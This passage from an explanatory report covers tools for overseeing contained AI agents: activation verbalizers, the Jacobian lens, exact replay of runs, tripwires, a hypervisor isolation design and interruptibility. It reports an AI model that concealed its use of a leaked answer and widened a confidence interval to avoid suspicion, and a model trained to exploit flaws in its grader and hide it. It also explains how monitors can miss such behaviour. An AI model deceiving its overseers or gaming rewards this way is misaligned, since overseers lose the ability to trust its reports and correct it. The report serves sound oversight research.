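where $\hat h(z)$ is the activation rebuilt from the description. Suppose the studied model is halfway through a couplet and already has the rhyme "rabbit" in its activations. The verbalizer writes several descriptions, among them "a short poem" and "a comic couplet about an animal, probably ending in *rabbit*". If the reconstructor gets closer to the real activation with the second, reinforcement learning makes descriptions of that kind more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions it receives.

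Both models begin as copies of the studied model, but a fresh copy produces nonsense when it receives a raw activation. The researchers therefore first trained the pair on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and listed what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. They measured progress by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

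Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score guarantees that the description carries information about the activation, because the reconstructor has no other input, but a human reader may not get the same information from it. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

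A good score for a whole description also doesn't mean that each claim in it is true. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The descriptions are also incomplete, since a score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained.

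The reconstructor lets researchers test whether the studied model uses what the verbalizer describes. They can edit a description, rebuild an activation from both the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the model's real activations. When they changed the rabbit in a description to a mouse (and its carrots to cheese), Claude Opus 4.6 stopped using the rabbit rhyme and usually ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked cleanly only about half the time.

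In another experiment, the edited description did not contain the new answer. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently did not occur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

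### Asking a question or reading a description

An oracle is convenient when overseers have a question, but the question can suggest an answer. If they ask whether the model represents a user as Russian, the oracle may output yes without support from the activations. A natural language autoencoder is not given a question, so a mention of Russian in its output is better evidence.

Anthropic's auditors had a case of this kind before the release of Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian to messages written entirely in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka, which had looked like a possible cause. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint clues. The auditors searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English with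 responses still in the original language. They would have struggled to think of the right question for an oracle, but once they had the hypothesis, they could check it without the verbalizer.

The autoencoder takes much more compute. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Overseers of a boxed agent would have to choose which moments to examine, perhaps with a probe that takes little compute. Anthropic has used verbalizers in its pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026 the researchers planned to include them in future audits to check whether models recognise tests.

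### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method that produces single words without needing a second language model. The method uses the studied model's later layers to find a direction for each word the model might be disposed to say.

Suppose somebody makes a tiny change to one number in the residual stream at a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors. The derivative is the rate at which a final number changes as the middle number changes. With thousands of numbers at each end, the derivatives form a large table called a Jacobian matrix. The Jacobian lens averages these tables over a thousand prompts:

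$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

In this formula, $\ell$ is the middle layer, $t$ is the token where the change occurs, and $t'$ is the same token or any later one. The average matters because an activation's effect depends on the prompt. Strengthening the concept of a spider may make the model more likely to say "eight" when asked about legs and "silk" when asked about materials. Averaging over many unrelated prompts largely removes these prompt-specific effects and leaves a general tendency to say "spider".

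To read an activation, researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then convert the result to token scores the way the model normally converts its final vectors. The highest-scoring words are the readout. Researchers can also extract the direction for any single word and use it to change the activation. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model.

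The lens can reveal a step of reasoning that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first, and the word "spider" appears in the readout at the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped "spider" for "ant". If an activation contained 6 units of the "spider" direction and 1 unit of the "ant" direction, they would exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

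They repeated this on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the top-ranked answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also tried swapping the answers themselves, because the "spider" direction might already contain a little of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model identified the animal before it retrieved the number of legs.

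A further experiment tested whether one direction could serve several purposes. If so, replacing France with China should change the answer whether the prompt asks about the capital, the language or the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and doubling the strength raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that had been weak in the readout before the swap, so an overseer should probably give more weight to a strong reading.

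These experiments help address the problem that a probe may detect something the model does not use. Gurnee and colleagues built directions for intermediate concepts by averaging activations, much as one would for a probe. They then split each direction into a part made from a few of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the word directions in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%.

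However, a model does some things without using these directions. In one test, researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped its "Spanish" direction for "French". The model named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it kept writing fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, a model broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When asked for the length of a line, it gave the number, and numbers appeared in the lens.

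Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. If training has made a harmful behaviour habitual, the model may carry it out without representing it in a form close to speech. The lens also works one token at a time, so a plan with no single-token name may not show up clearly. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Even so, the lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, which makes it practical for screening large numbers of transcripts.

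### The answer-key case

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. It describes an episode that shows what a verbalizer can add to a transcript. An earlier version of the model had instructions to estimate a number without reading certain database records, because they contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results.

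The model submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from. It also had to supply a confidence interval, a range meant to show how uncertain the estimate was. It knew the exact figure but deliberately widened the range, writing in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

The verbalizer's description of the moment after the answer appeared included the sentence "I cannot undo seeing this information". Another description included the leaked value, 0.917, and a statement that knowing it changed the model's situation. The description of the moment when the model was choosing the interval mentioned a need "to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

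The best evidence for a cover-up is what the model wrote and did, which anyone with the transcript could check. The activations are consistent with this. Sparse autoencoder features that Anthropic associates with cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer was visible, and features for avoiding suspicion were active while the model set the interval. But this evidence is not fully independent, because both tools read the same model's activations, which by then contained information about the model's own suspicious sentences. Anthropic describes no experiment that changed the activations in this episode to see whether the model would behave differently.

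The internal evidence mainly adds information about the start of the episode. No features of concern were active when the model wrote the query, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was an accident. This matters because an overseer would respond differently to a model that had planned the search. However, the absence of such features is weaker evidence than the features that did appear, because an autoencoder can lack the relevant feature. In another episode on the same card, the verbalizer's output mentioned grading on about a tenth of the tokens while the autoencoder showed no sign of it, and Anthropic suspected that its autoencoder was at fault.

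### Invented details

Verbalizers often produce false statements. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave theirs an activation from a text about Korean historical records, its description had the right subject and period but named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Such errors were common and remained about as frequent throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

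The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. By that standard, repeated references to suspicion in the answer-key case would deserve more trust than the exact wording of any one of them. However, the researchers could verify only claims about the text, because there is no comparable record of what the model suspects or intends.

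They tried to work around this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by changing the situation and checking whether the descriptions changed too. They took descriptions of 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of them mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those 10, Opus 4.6 had never mentioned a test in its text. Only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate of awareness fell or stayed the same on every one.

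These results suggest that the verbalizer detects something real, but its rates are useful mainly for comparisons. On a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the verbalizer found less evaluation awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because the sampled tokens missed the passage where the model expressed it. On Mythos Preview, a probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so overseers would have picked out rather different transcripts depending on which one they used.

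Oracles also fabricate answers, and the wording of a question can make this worse. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by as much as 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, produced a confident explanation about memorable brand names. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

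### A copy of the model as its own interpreter

Researchers usually build a verbalizer from a copy of the model they want to study. The copy's weights are already suited to that model's activations, and Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can. But if a boxed model has learned to conceal something, a copy of it starts with the same training and may conceal it too.

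Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the rebuilding task discourages such concealment, since leaving out important information lowers the score. In one encouraging case, a version of Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. A verbalizer that began as a copy of this model still described the model's habits as known biases of the scoring system. With the verbalizer's help, automated auditors could find the root cause without access to the training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools.

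Some of the detail in those descriptions may have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the activations. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study, and the verbalizer, a copy of the model, had the same knowledge and sometimes named the study. A faint cue in the activations may have been enough for it to fill in the rest. The overseer would still have learned something true about what the model knew, but not necessarily what it was using at that moment. The secret-word tests are less open to this doubt because the oracle came from the original Gemma and had never learned the secrets.

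The result also depended on which layer the activations came from. The output of verbalizers trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits, but not the scoring system that explained them.

### Readable traces in narrowly trained models

Researchers often fine-tune their test models on a single subject, which may make secrets too easy to find. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually readable traces in activations. A model trained only on risky financial advice may show signs of finance even when the prompt is unrelated to money. An overseer can see the trace by running the same harmless prompt through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracting one set of activations from the other. A verbalizer that outputs "finance" after this procedure may have detected a side effect of how the test model was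 made.

Mixing ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data reduces the problem, because the model then has to handle other subjects normally. For the secret-word test, Karvonen and colleagues used models whose fine-tuning data was 90% general chat. The share was 50% for the models trained to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice. On these models, their oracles scored about 2 out of 5 on average, the same as an existing method designed for comparing models. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject of the fine-tuning, while higher scores required detecting that something was wrong with the model. Most of the bad-advice models behaved normally outside their subject, so there may have been little else to detect.

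Even with the added conversations, such a model differs from the original in only one or two ways. A company's full training process changes many things at once, and a goal that developed gradually during it might leave a much fainter trace. Verbalizers may therefore do worse on ordinary models than on the test models. The Russian replies are better evidence of how they would do on ordinary models, because nobody had planted the fault and the auditors could confirm it in the training data.

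## Pausing a run and replaying it exactly

Probes and verbalizers need activations, and a model normally discards most of them as soon as it has produced the next token. If someone notices a suspicious sentence in a transcript a week later, the overseers can still examine the activations from just before it, provided they have a good enough record of the run to make the model compute them again exactly. Such a record also lets them pause a run partway through, inspect it and resume.

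### What a snapshot has to hold

The software can stop a language model between any two tokens without damaging the computation. To continue the run later exactly as it would have gone without the pause, the overseers need a snapshot of everything that could affect the next token.

The snapshot must identify the exact version of the weights, since companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. It must also contain every token so far, including the system prompt, any hidden reasoning and the replies from tools. Saving only the text is slightly risky because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

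The attention cache is the largest item. For each token, every attention layer computes vectors called keys and values, which it uses to find and retrieve information when processing later tokens. The software keeps these vectors in memory so it doesn't have to recompute them at every step.

The software must also save the state of the random-number generator. The seed is enough to restart a run from the beginning, but resuming at token 5,000 also requires the generator's position in its sequence of draws. This gets harder on a server that handles many requests together, because a request can change slots as others finish. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) therefore attaches the generator's state to the request itself, so that the request gets the same random numbers in any slot.

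If the model is an agent, the snapshot also needs its files, running programs, open browser sessions and anything else its tools can change. The overseers should also record the sampling settings, the software versions, and the type and number of processors. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only if all of these stay the same and the software divides the model among processors in the same way.

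### Two kinds of replay

The simpler kind of replay feeds the recorded tokens back into the model. Suppose the record reads "I do not know". The software supplies "I", and the model computes its activations and a probability for every possible next token. The software ignores the probabilities and supplies "do", the next token in the record. No token is chosen at random, so this kind of replay needs no seed.

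Replay works because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A model that reads a finished sentence therefore does the same computation, apart from rounding, as it did while writing the sentence. It can process many tokens at once because they are known in advance. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-42* that processing known tokens is typically 10 to 100 times as efficient as generating new ones.

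In the other kind of replay, the model chooses each token again, which requires the seed and nearly everything else in the snapshot. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues meant this kind of replay when they required reproducibility.

| Part of the snapshot | Feeding the tokens back | Generating the run again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights version | Needed | Needed |
| Tokens | Needed for the whole run | Needed up to the starting point |
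| Attention cache | The model rebuilds it | Saves time and avoids rounding differences |
| Random-generator state | Not needed | Needed |
| Tools and files | Not needed, since the tokens include the replies | Needed |
| Same software and hardware | Needed only for identical bits | Needed |

Overseers who want to try a new probe on an old transcript should feed its tokens back through the model. This works even if nobody planned for a replay, and small numerical errors can't change the text. Generating the run again tests whether the recorded conditions produce the recorded behaviour. If the new text matches the old one exactly, the overseers have good evidence that the log is genuine and that they haven't missed an input. If it doesn't match, somebody may have altered the log, or the model may have received an unrecorded input. But rounding differences can also cause a mismatch, so the test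 is informative only if the overseers have eliminated them.

Rounding can change activations slightly even when the tokens are fixed, because software often adds numbers in one order when a model reads and in another when it writes. Researchers may also study activations with a different program from the one that served the model. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, developers matched a training program to an inference program (one that runs a finished model) bit for bit, using a small Qwen model. Most probes shouldn't need such precision, although rounding could move a score across the threshold if it was already very close.

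### Storing the record and recomputing the rest

Take a model with 80 layers, a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, and 16-bit numbers, which occupy two bytes each. If the overseers save the residual stream at every layer throughout a run of 100,000 tokens, they need

$$100{,}000 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 131 \text{ GB}$$

The attention cache is smaller. In this model each layer has eight key-value heads, each of which produces a key and a value of 128 numbers per token:

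$$100{,}000 \times 80 \times 2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 33 \text{ GB}$$

The first 2 in this product counts the key and the value, and the last one counts bytes.

The token record lists each token's position in the model's vocabulary. At four bytes per token, the record of the whole run takes up 0.4 MB, about 330,000 times less than the residual stream. A thousand such runs would produce 131 terabytes of activations but only 400 MB of token records.

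Overseers can therefore store the tokens and recompute the activations when they have a question. A probe can score each activation as the model computes it and keep only the score, so they don't need 131 GB of free space. Saving the cache makes sense at a few points where they expect to restart often. A snapshot halfway through the run would contain about 16 GB of cache, and the model wouldn't have to reprocess the first 50,000 tokens at each restart.

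This saves storage only if the developer keeps the weights. A model of this shape might have 70 billion of them, which take up 140 GB, but one copy is enough for every run. If the developer deletes an old version's weights, people can still read its token records as text, but they can't recover the activations.

### Why identical requests diverge

On most servers, the same prompt can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the top-scoring token. The differences come from how computers add numbers.

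A computer stores a number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every step, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might add 1,000, 1, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,001, which rounds to 1,000. Adding each 4 then gives 1,004, which also rounds to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair rounds to 1,000 and the second gives 8. Their sum, 1,008, rounds to 1,010. The exact total is 1,009.

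Language models add long lists of numbers at every layer, and graphics processors divide this work among their cores. When a server has only one request, the processor may split each sum into parts to keep all its cores busy. When it has many requests, it can give each core a whole sum. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. As a result, other users' requests can change the last digits of the numbers computed for your request, even though they pass no information into it.

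*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, popularised this explanation. It replaced the common idea that the order depends on which core finishes first, an idea that also appears in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and got identical results each time. It argued that the operations a language model needs to generate text rarely involve a race between cores.

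The difference matters to overseers because anybody who runs the machine can control the batch size, whereas races would be hard to control. But the company's account isn't quite complete. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, found that on one type of Nvidia processor, repeated runs of a single prompt could diverge even with no other requests present. The default attention software caused the variation, which stopped when they disabled it. In one case, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, enough for another token to overtake it.

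Once a replay produces a different token, the model reads that token at every later step, and the two texts soon have little in common. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

### Adding in the same order every time

To measure the problem, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

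The company then rewrote the operations that add up lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. With this batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Batch-invariant software is slower because the processor can no longer divide each job in whichever way is fastest. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention operation reduced the 55 seconds to 42.

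The method also works when the temperature is above zero, as long as the random draws are repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, added a seed for each request. The software calculates the random numbers from this seed, so they don't depend on which other requests are running. In the developers' tests, the same prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of about 34% with the two faster attention methods.

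LMSYS and its partners then repeated an entire reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, and obtained identical training curves. This bears on Byrnes's doubt about resetting systems that keep learning. If developers can replay the learning, they can in principle reconstruct the weights at any moment from the starting weights and a record of the inputs. But nobody appears to have tried this on a system that learns continuously in use, and the record would have to include everything the system had ever learned from.

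### Keeping more digits

Yuan and colleagues studied a different remedy, computing in higher precision. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps the equivalent of two or three decimal digits. FP32 uses twice as many bits and keeps about seven. The order of addition still affects the result in FP32, but so slightly that it rarely changes which token ranks first.

They ran four models at a temperature of zero on 12 configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and none in FP32. That set has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. MATH500 is larger and more informative, and more than 90% of the answers to it diverged somewhere in BF16,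 compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Reasoning models are the hardest to replay exactly because their chains of thought are long and the two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. This is a problem for anyone overseeing an agent, because agent runs also tend to be long.

FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before use. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

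Batch-invariant computation gives exact repeats, but usually only on the same kind of machine with the same software. Extra precision doesn't guarantee exact repeats, but it greatly reduces divergence between machines. It would therefore be more useful to an outside institute checking a developer's log on its own hardware, provided the developer had also used extra precision for the original run.

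### Cheaper exact repeats in 2026

By 2026 exact repetition had become a standard option, but in vLLM, another popular program for running models, the feature was still in beta. The program's manual page, *Batch Invariance*, lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors and dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's largest open model. In an earlier version of the page, the feature required one of Nvidia's newer H- or B-series processors.

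Much of the recent research tries to avoid slowing every request when only one needs an exact repeat. Gond and colleagues report that a server in normal mode produced 931 tokens a second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed an exact repeat, the whole batch had to use slower operations and the total fell to 415 tokens a second.

With their alternative, LLM-42, the server generates tokens the fast way, then feeds them back in fixed-size blocks so that the check always adds numbers in the same order. If the check produces a different token, the server discards everything from that point and resumes there. LLM-42 thus uses the first kind of replay to enforce the second. More than half of requests needed no correction.

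Zhao and colleagues' system keeps the fast operations but processes each prompt alone, then pads every generation batch to a fixed size with dummy entries so that the processor always has the same amount of work. On three large models, it handled 15% to 324% more work in the same time than batch-invariant software.

Qi and colleagues protect only the requests that need it. One version of their method gives each request a row of fixed width and keeps the number of rows constant, so neighbouring requests can change without altering the protected request's arithmetic. This version added 5–7% to vLLM's running time, whereas batch-invariant computation more than doubled it. Without protection, two runs of the same request with different neighbours produced the same text only 53% of the time.

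These comparisons need some caution because each team chose the conditions under which it measured its rivals. In one test by Qi and colleagues, their imitation of Zhao's system took more than three times as long as ordinary batching, but they gave it only four requests to fill a batch built for 256. They tested no models with more than 14 billion parameters and no mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the largest models are of this type. Neither team promises identical results on a different kind of processor.

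Even so, an overhead of a few per cent, or even a doubling, seems acceptable for a safety test. The harder part is remembering to use the deterministic settings from the start, which overseers have to do if they want to generate a run again exactly. If the original run took place on an ordinary busy server, the batch size may have changed thousands of times, and switching on deterministic software afterwards won't reproduce those changes. Overseers can still feed the tokens back in and get very nearly the original activations.

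### Runs that used live services

Suppose a boxed agent looks up a share price, receives 52.30 and decides to sell. The next day the price is 49. A replay that contacts the live service gives the agent a different input, so reusing the random seed won't make the replay exact.

The usual solution is to record every reply and supply the recording during the replay. The agent asks for the price, the software returns the recorded 52.30, and the run continues as before. But this works only while the agent makes the same requests. If the overseers edit the prompt to see how the run changes, the agent may ask about another company, for which they have no recorded reply. They can then query the live service and get today's answer, invent a plausible one, or stop. In each case they no longer know exactly what the agent would have seen if it had made that request during the original run.

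Some requests also change the service. If the agent placed an order in the first run, sending the request again would place a second one, and restoring the agent's own files wouldn't cancel the first. When the outside service is another company's AI model, the overseers probably don't control its seed, batch size or version. An agent that contacts two services at once may act on whichever reply arrives first, so the record has to include the order in which the replies arrived.

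Overseers can avoid most of this by putting a copy of the service inside the box. A copied database can be saved in the snapshot and restored with everything else. The internet as a whole can't be copied this way, and a copy may differ from the real service in ways the model can notice. Overseers can therefore replay the path that a run with live access took, but can only partly reproduce what would have happened on a different path.

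### Halting a run

The software can pause a model by not requesting another token. If the snapshot is complete and the model has no access to a clock, its later input need not contain any sign of the pause.

A tripwire pauses a run automatically. It can fire when a probe's score crosses a threshold, when the model tries to open a file outside its working folder, or when data leaves for an unlisted address. To prevent harm, the check must finish before the action takes effect. If a probe scores a message only after it has left the box, the tripwire can alert the overseers but can't stop the message.

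Pausing a run is a better response to most alarms than ending it. When a behaviour is rare, about 99 in 100 alarms can be false even with a good probe, as in the earlier example. If every alarm ended the run, long tasks would almost never finish, and the overseers would soon be tempted to switch the tripwire off. With a snapshot, a false alarm only delays the run until somebody checks it and resumes the run.

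This raises the question of who may press it. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose a hypervisor for isolating dangerous models and give an unusually specific answer. A hypervisor is a layer of control beneath a running system that decides which hardware the system can use. Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model works normally, but the hypervisor controls and monitors every channel.
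2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or keeps additional logs.
3. Severed: the model loses all its channels, but its processors stay on so that overseers can examine their memory.
4. Offline: all the processors lose power, and machinery physically disconnects the cables.
5. Decapitation: the machinery damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
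6. Immolation: fire, flooding or some other means destroys the hardware.

The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but can never relax it. Seven administrators share a control console. Any three of them can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to relax it. A model that had won over four administrators could therefore neither free itself nor stop the other three from shutting it down. Three mistaken or malicious administrators could also halt a useful system, a risk that Mickens and colleagues accept for the sake of safety.

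The console and the hypervisor also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline, so cutting the connection to the overseers doesn't leave the model running unsupervised.

The severed level is the most useful for interpretability. Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate processors with separate memory. The hypervisor can pause the model's processors, read and change their contents, advance them one instruction at a time, and resume them. Overseers could also send a severed model simulated inputs and watch how it responds. Taking the model offline erases anything that exists only in working memory, including the attention cache and the latest activations. Overseers could recompute these later only if the token record and the generator's state had been saved to permanent storage.

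Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine but did not build or test any of it. It needs special chips, and it leaves open how to recognise misbehaviour. The hypervisor would also handle every exchange between the model and the graphics processors that do most of its computation, which would slow the model by an amount nobody has measured. The plan to log the model's intermediate states also seems to need a lot of storage. In the storage example, the residual stream alone takes 1.3 MB per token, so logging inputs and random draws would be more practical.

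### What a halt leaves unfinished outside the box

Stopping the model doesn't stop the effects of actions it has already taken. Suppose an agent is replacing a rule in a company's firewall, the system that blocks unwanted network traffic. If a tripwire halts the agent after it deletes the old rule but before it adds the new one, the company's server is left open to anyone, even though the model is contained.

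Halting an agent partway through a step can do more damage than letting it finish. Money may have left one account without reaching another, a database may be only half converted to a new format, or a job the agent started on a rented computer may still be running. The overseers may also not know which steps were in progress.

Databases avoid this problem by grouping related changes into transactions, which either happen completely or have no effect. A box can do the same by holding the agent's outgoing actions in a queue and releasing them only as complete sets. In the firewall example, the company's server would receive both the deletion and the new rule, or neither. Queuing slows the agent down, and it doesn't help with actions that need a reply before the agent can continue. For those, the overseers need a list of everything the agent has started and a way to finish or reverse each item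 by hand.

Resuming a run can also cause problems, because the outside world may have changed. After a two-day pause, a login may have expired, or a colleague may have fixed the firewall. The agent still has the old situation in its context and may act on it. If the overseers return to a snapshot from before an email went out, the agent may send the email again. Before they let the model continue, they should compare the snapshot with the current state of the outside world and tell the model what has changed. This makes the resumed run safer, but it is then no longer an exact continuation.

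### Interruptions that change what an agent learns

Halting a run doesn't change a language model's weights. But if developers later train the model on its runs, including the halted ones, the halts can influence what it learns.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how interrupting an agent can change what it learns. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which matters more and earns a larger reward. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. If sorting earns 0.6 and fetching earns 1, but rain interrupts half of the trips and those earn nothing, the average trip earns only 0.5. The interruptions were meant only to keep the robot dry, but they teach it to stay indoors and avoid the more important job.

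Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. It should learn neither to avoid them nor to seek them. Whether it does so can depend on a small detail of the learning method. Many methods keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. Two well-known methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, use these targets:

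$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning calculates values as if the agent will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took, even if a person forced it. With the rewards above and $\gamma$ set to 1, going outside has a value of 0.5 under Sarsa and 1 under Q-learning. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, as long as the agent still gets enough uninterrupted experience. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change makes Sarsa safe as well.

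The result concerns habits an agent learns from being interrupted. It is less reassuring about a system that already understands what an off switch does and can reason about the consequences.

Like Sarsa, reinforcement learning for language models usually trains on the actions the model actually took. If a halted run counts as a failure, training will discourage whatever tends to precede a halt. That may be dangerous behaviour, harmless work that often causes false alarms, or behaviour that makes a problem easy to detect. Leaving halted runs out of the training data removes the penalty but not all of the bias, because the model then learns only from runs in which no tripwire fired. Developers can avoid both effects by using boxed runs only as evidence and never for training, but they then give up whatever the model could have learned from them.

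## Fixing the random seed to compare runs

Once overseers can repeat a run exactly, they can repeat it with one thing changed, such as a line deleted from the prompt. If the random numbers stay the same, any difference in the model's output comes from that change.

Overseers can also keep a run the same up to a saved point, then continue it many times with different random seeds to see what the model tends to do from there. Fixing the seed instead lets them see what a change did to one run.

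### A random number for every token

Software can sample a token with a single random number, as in the earlier example. Another common method, the Gumbel-max rule, draws a number $u_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary and converts it into noise:

$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

The software then chooses the token with the largest $\log p_i + g_i$, where $p_i$ is the token's probability. The seed fixes every $u_i$ and therefore all the noise. The default sampler in PyTorch, a library that many language models run on, uses this rule, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025).

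Choosing the token with the largest $\log p_i + g_i$ selects each token with probability exactly $p_i$. This is the same as choosing the token with the smallest $(-\log u_i)/p_i$, which behaves like the wait for a bus on route $i$, where buses arrive at random at an average rate of $p_i$ per minute. The chance that the first bus to arrive belongs to route $i$ is that route's share of all the buses, which is $p_i$.

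Suppose three tokens are in contention and the seed gives draws of 0.441, 0.609 and 0.405. The noise is then 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. An edit to the prompt, an activation or a weight changes the probabilities but not the noise:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Original probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Original total | −0.31 | −0.50 | −2.20 |
| Probability after the edit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
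| Total after the edit | −0.49 | −0.22 | −2.20 |

The original model chooses A and the edited one chooses B. Since the noise is the same, the edit caused the switch.

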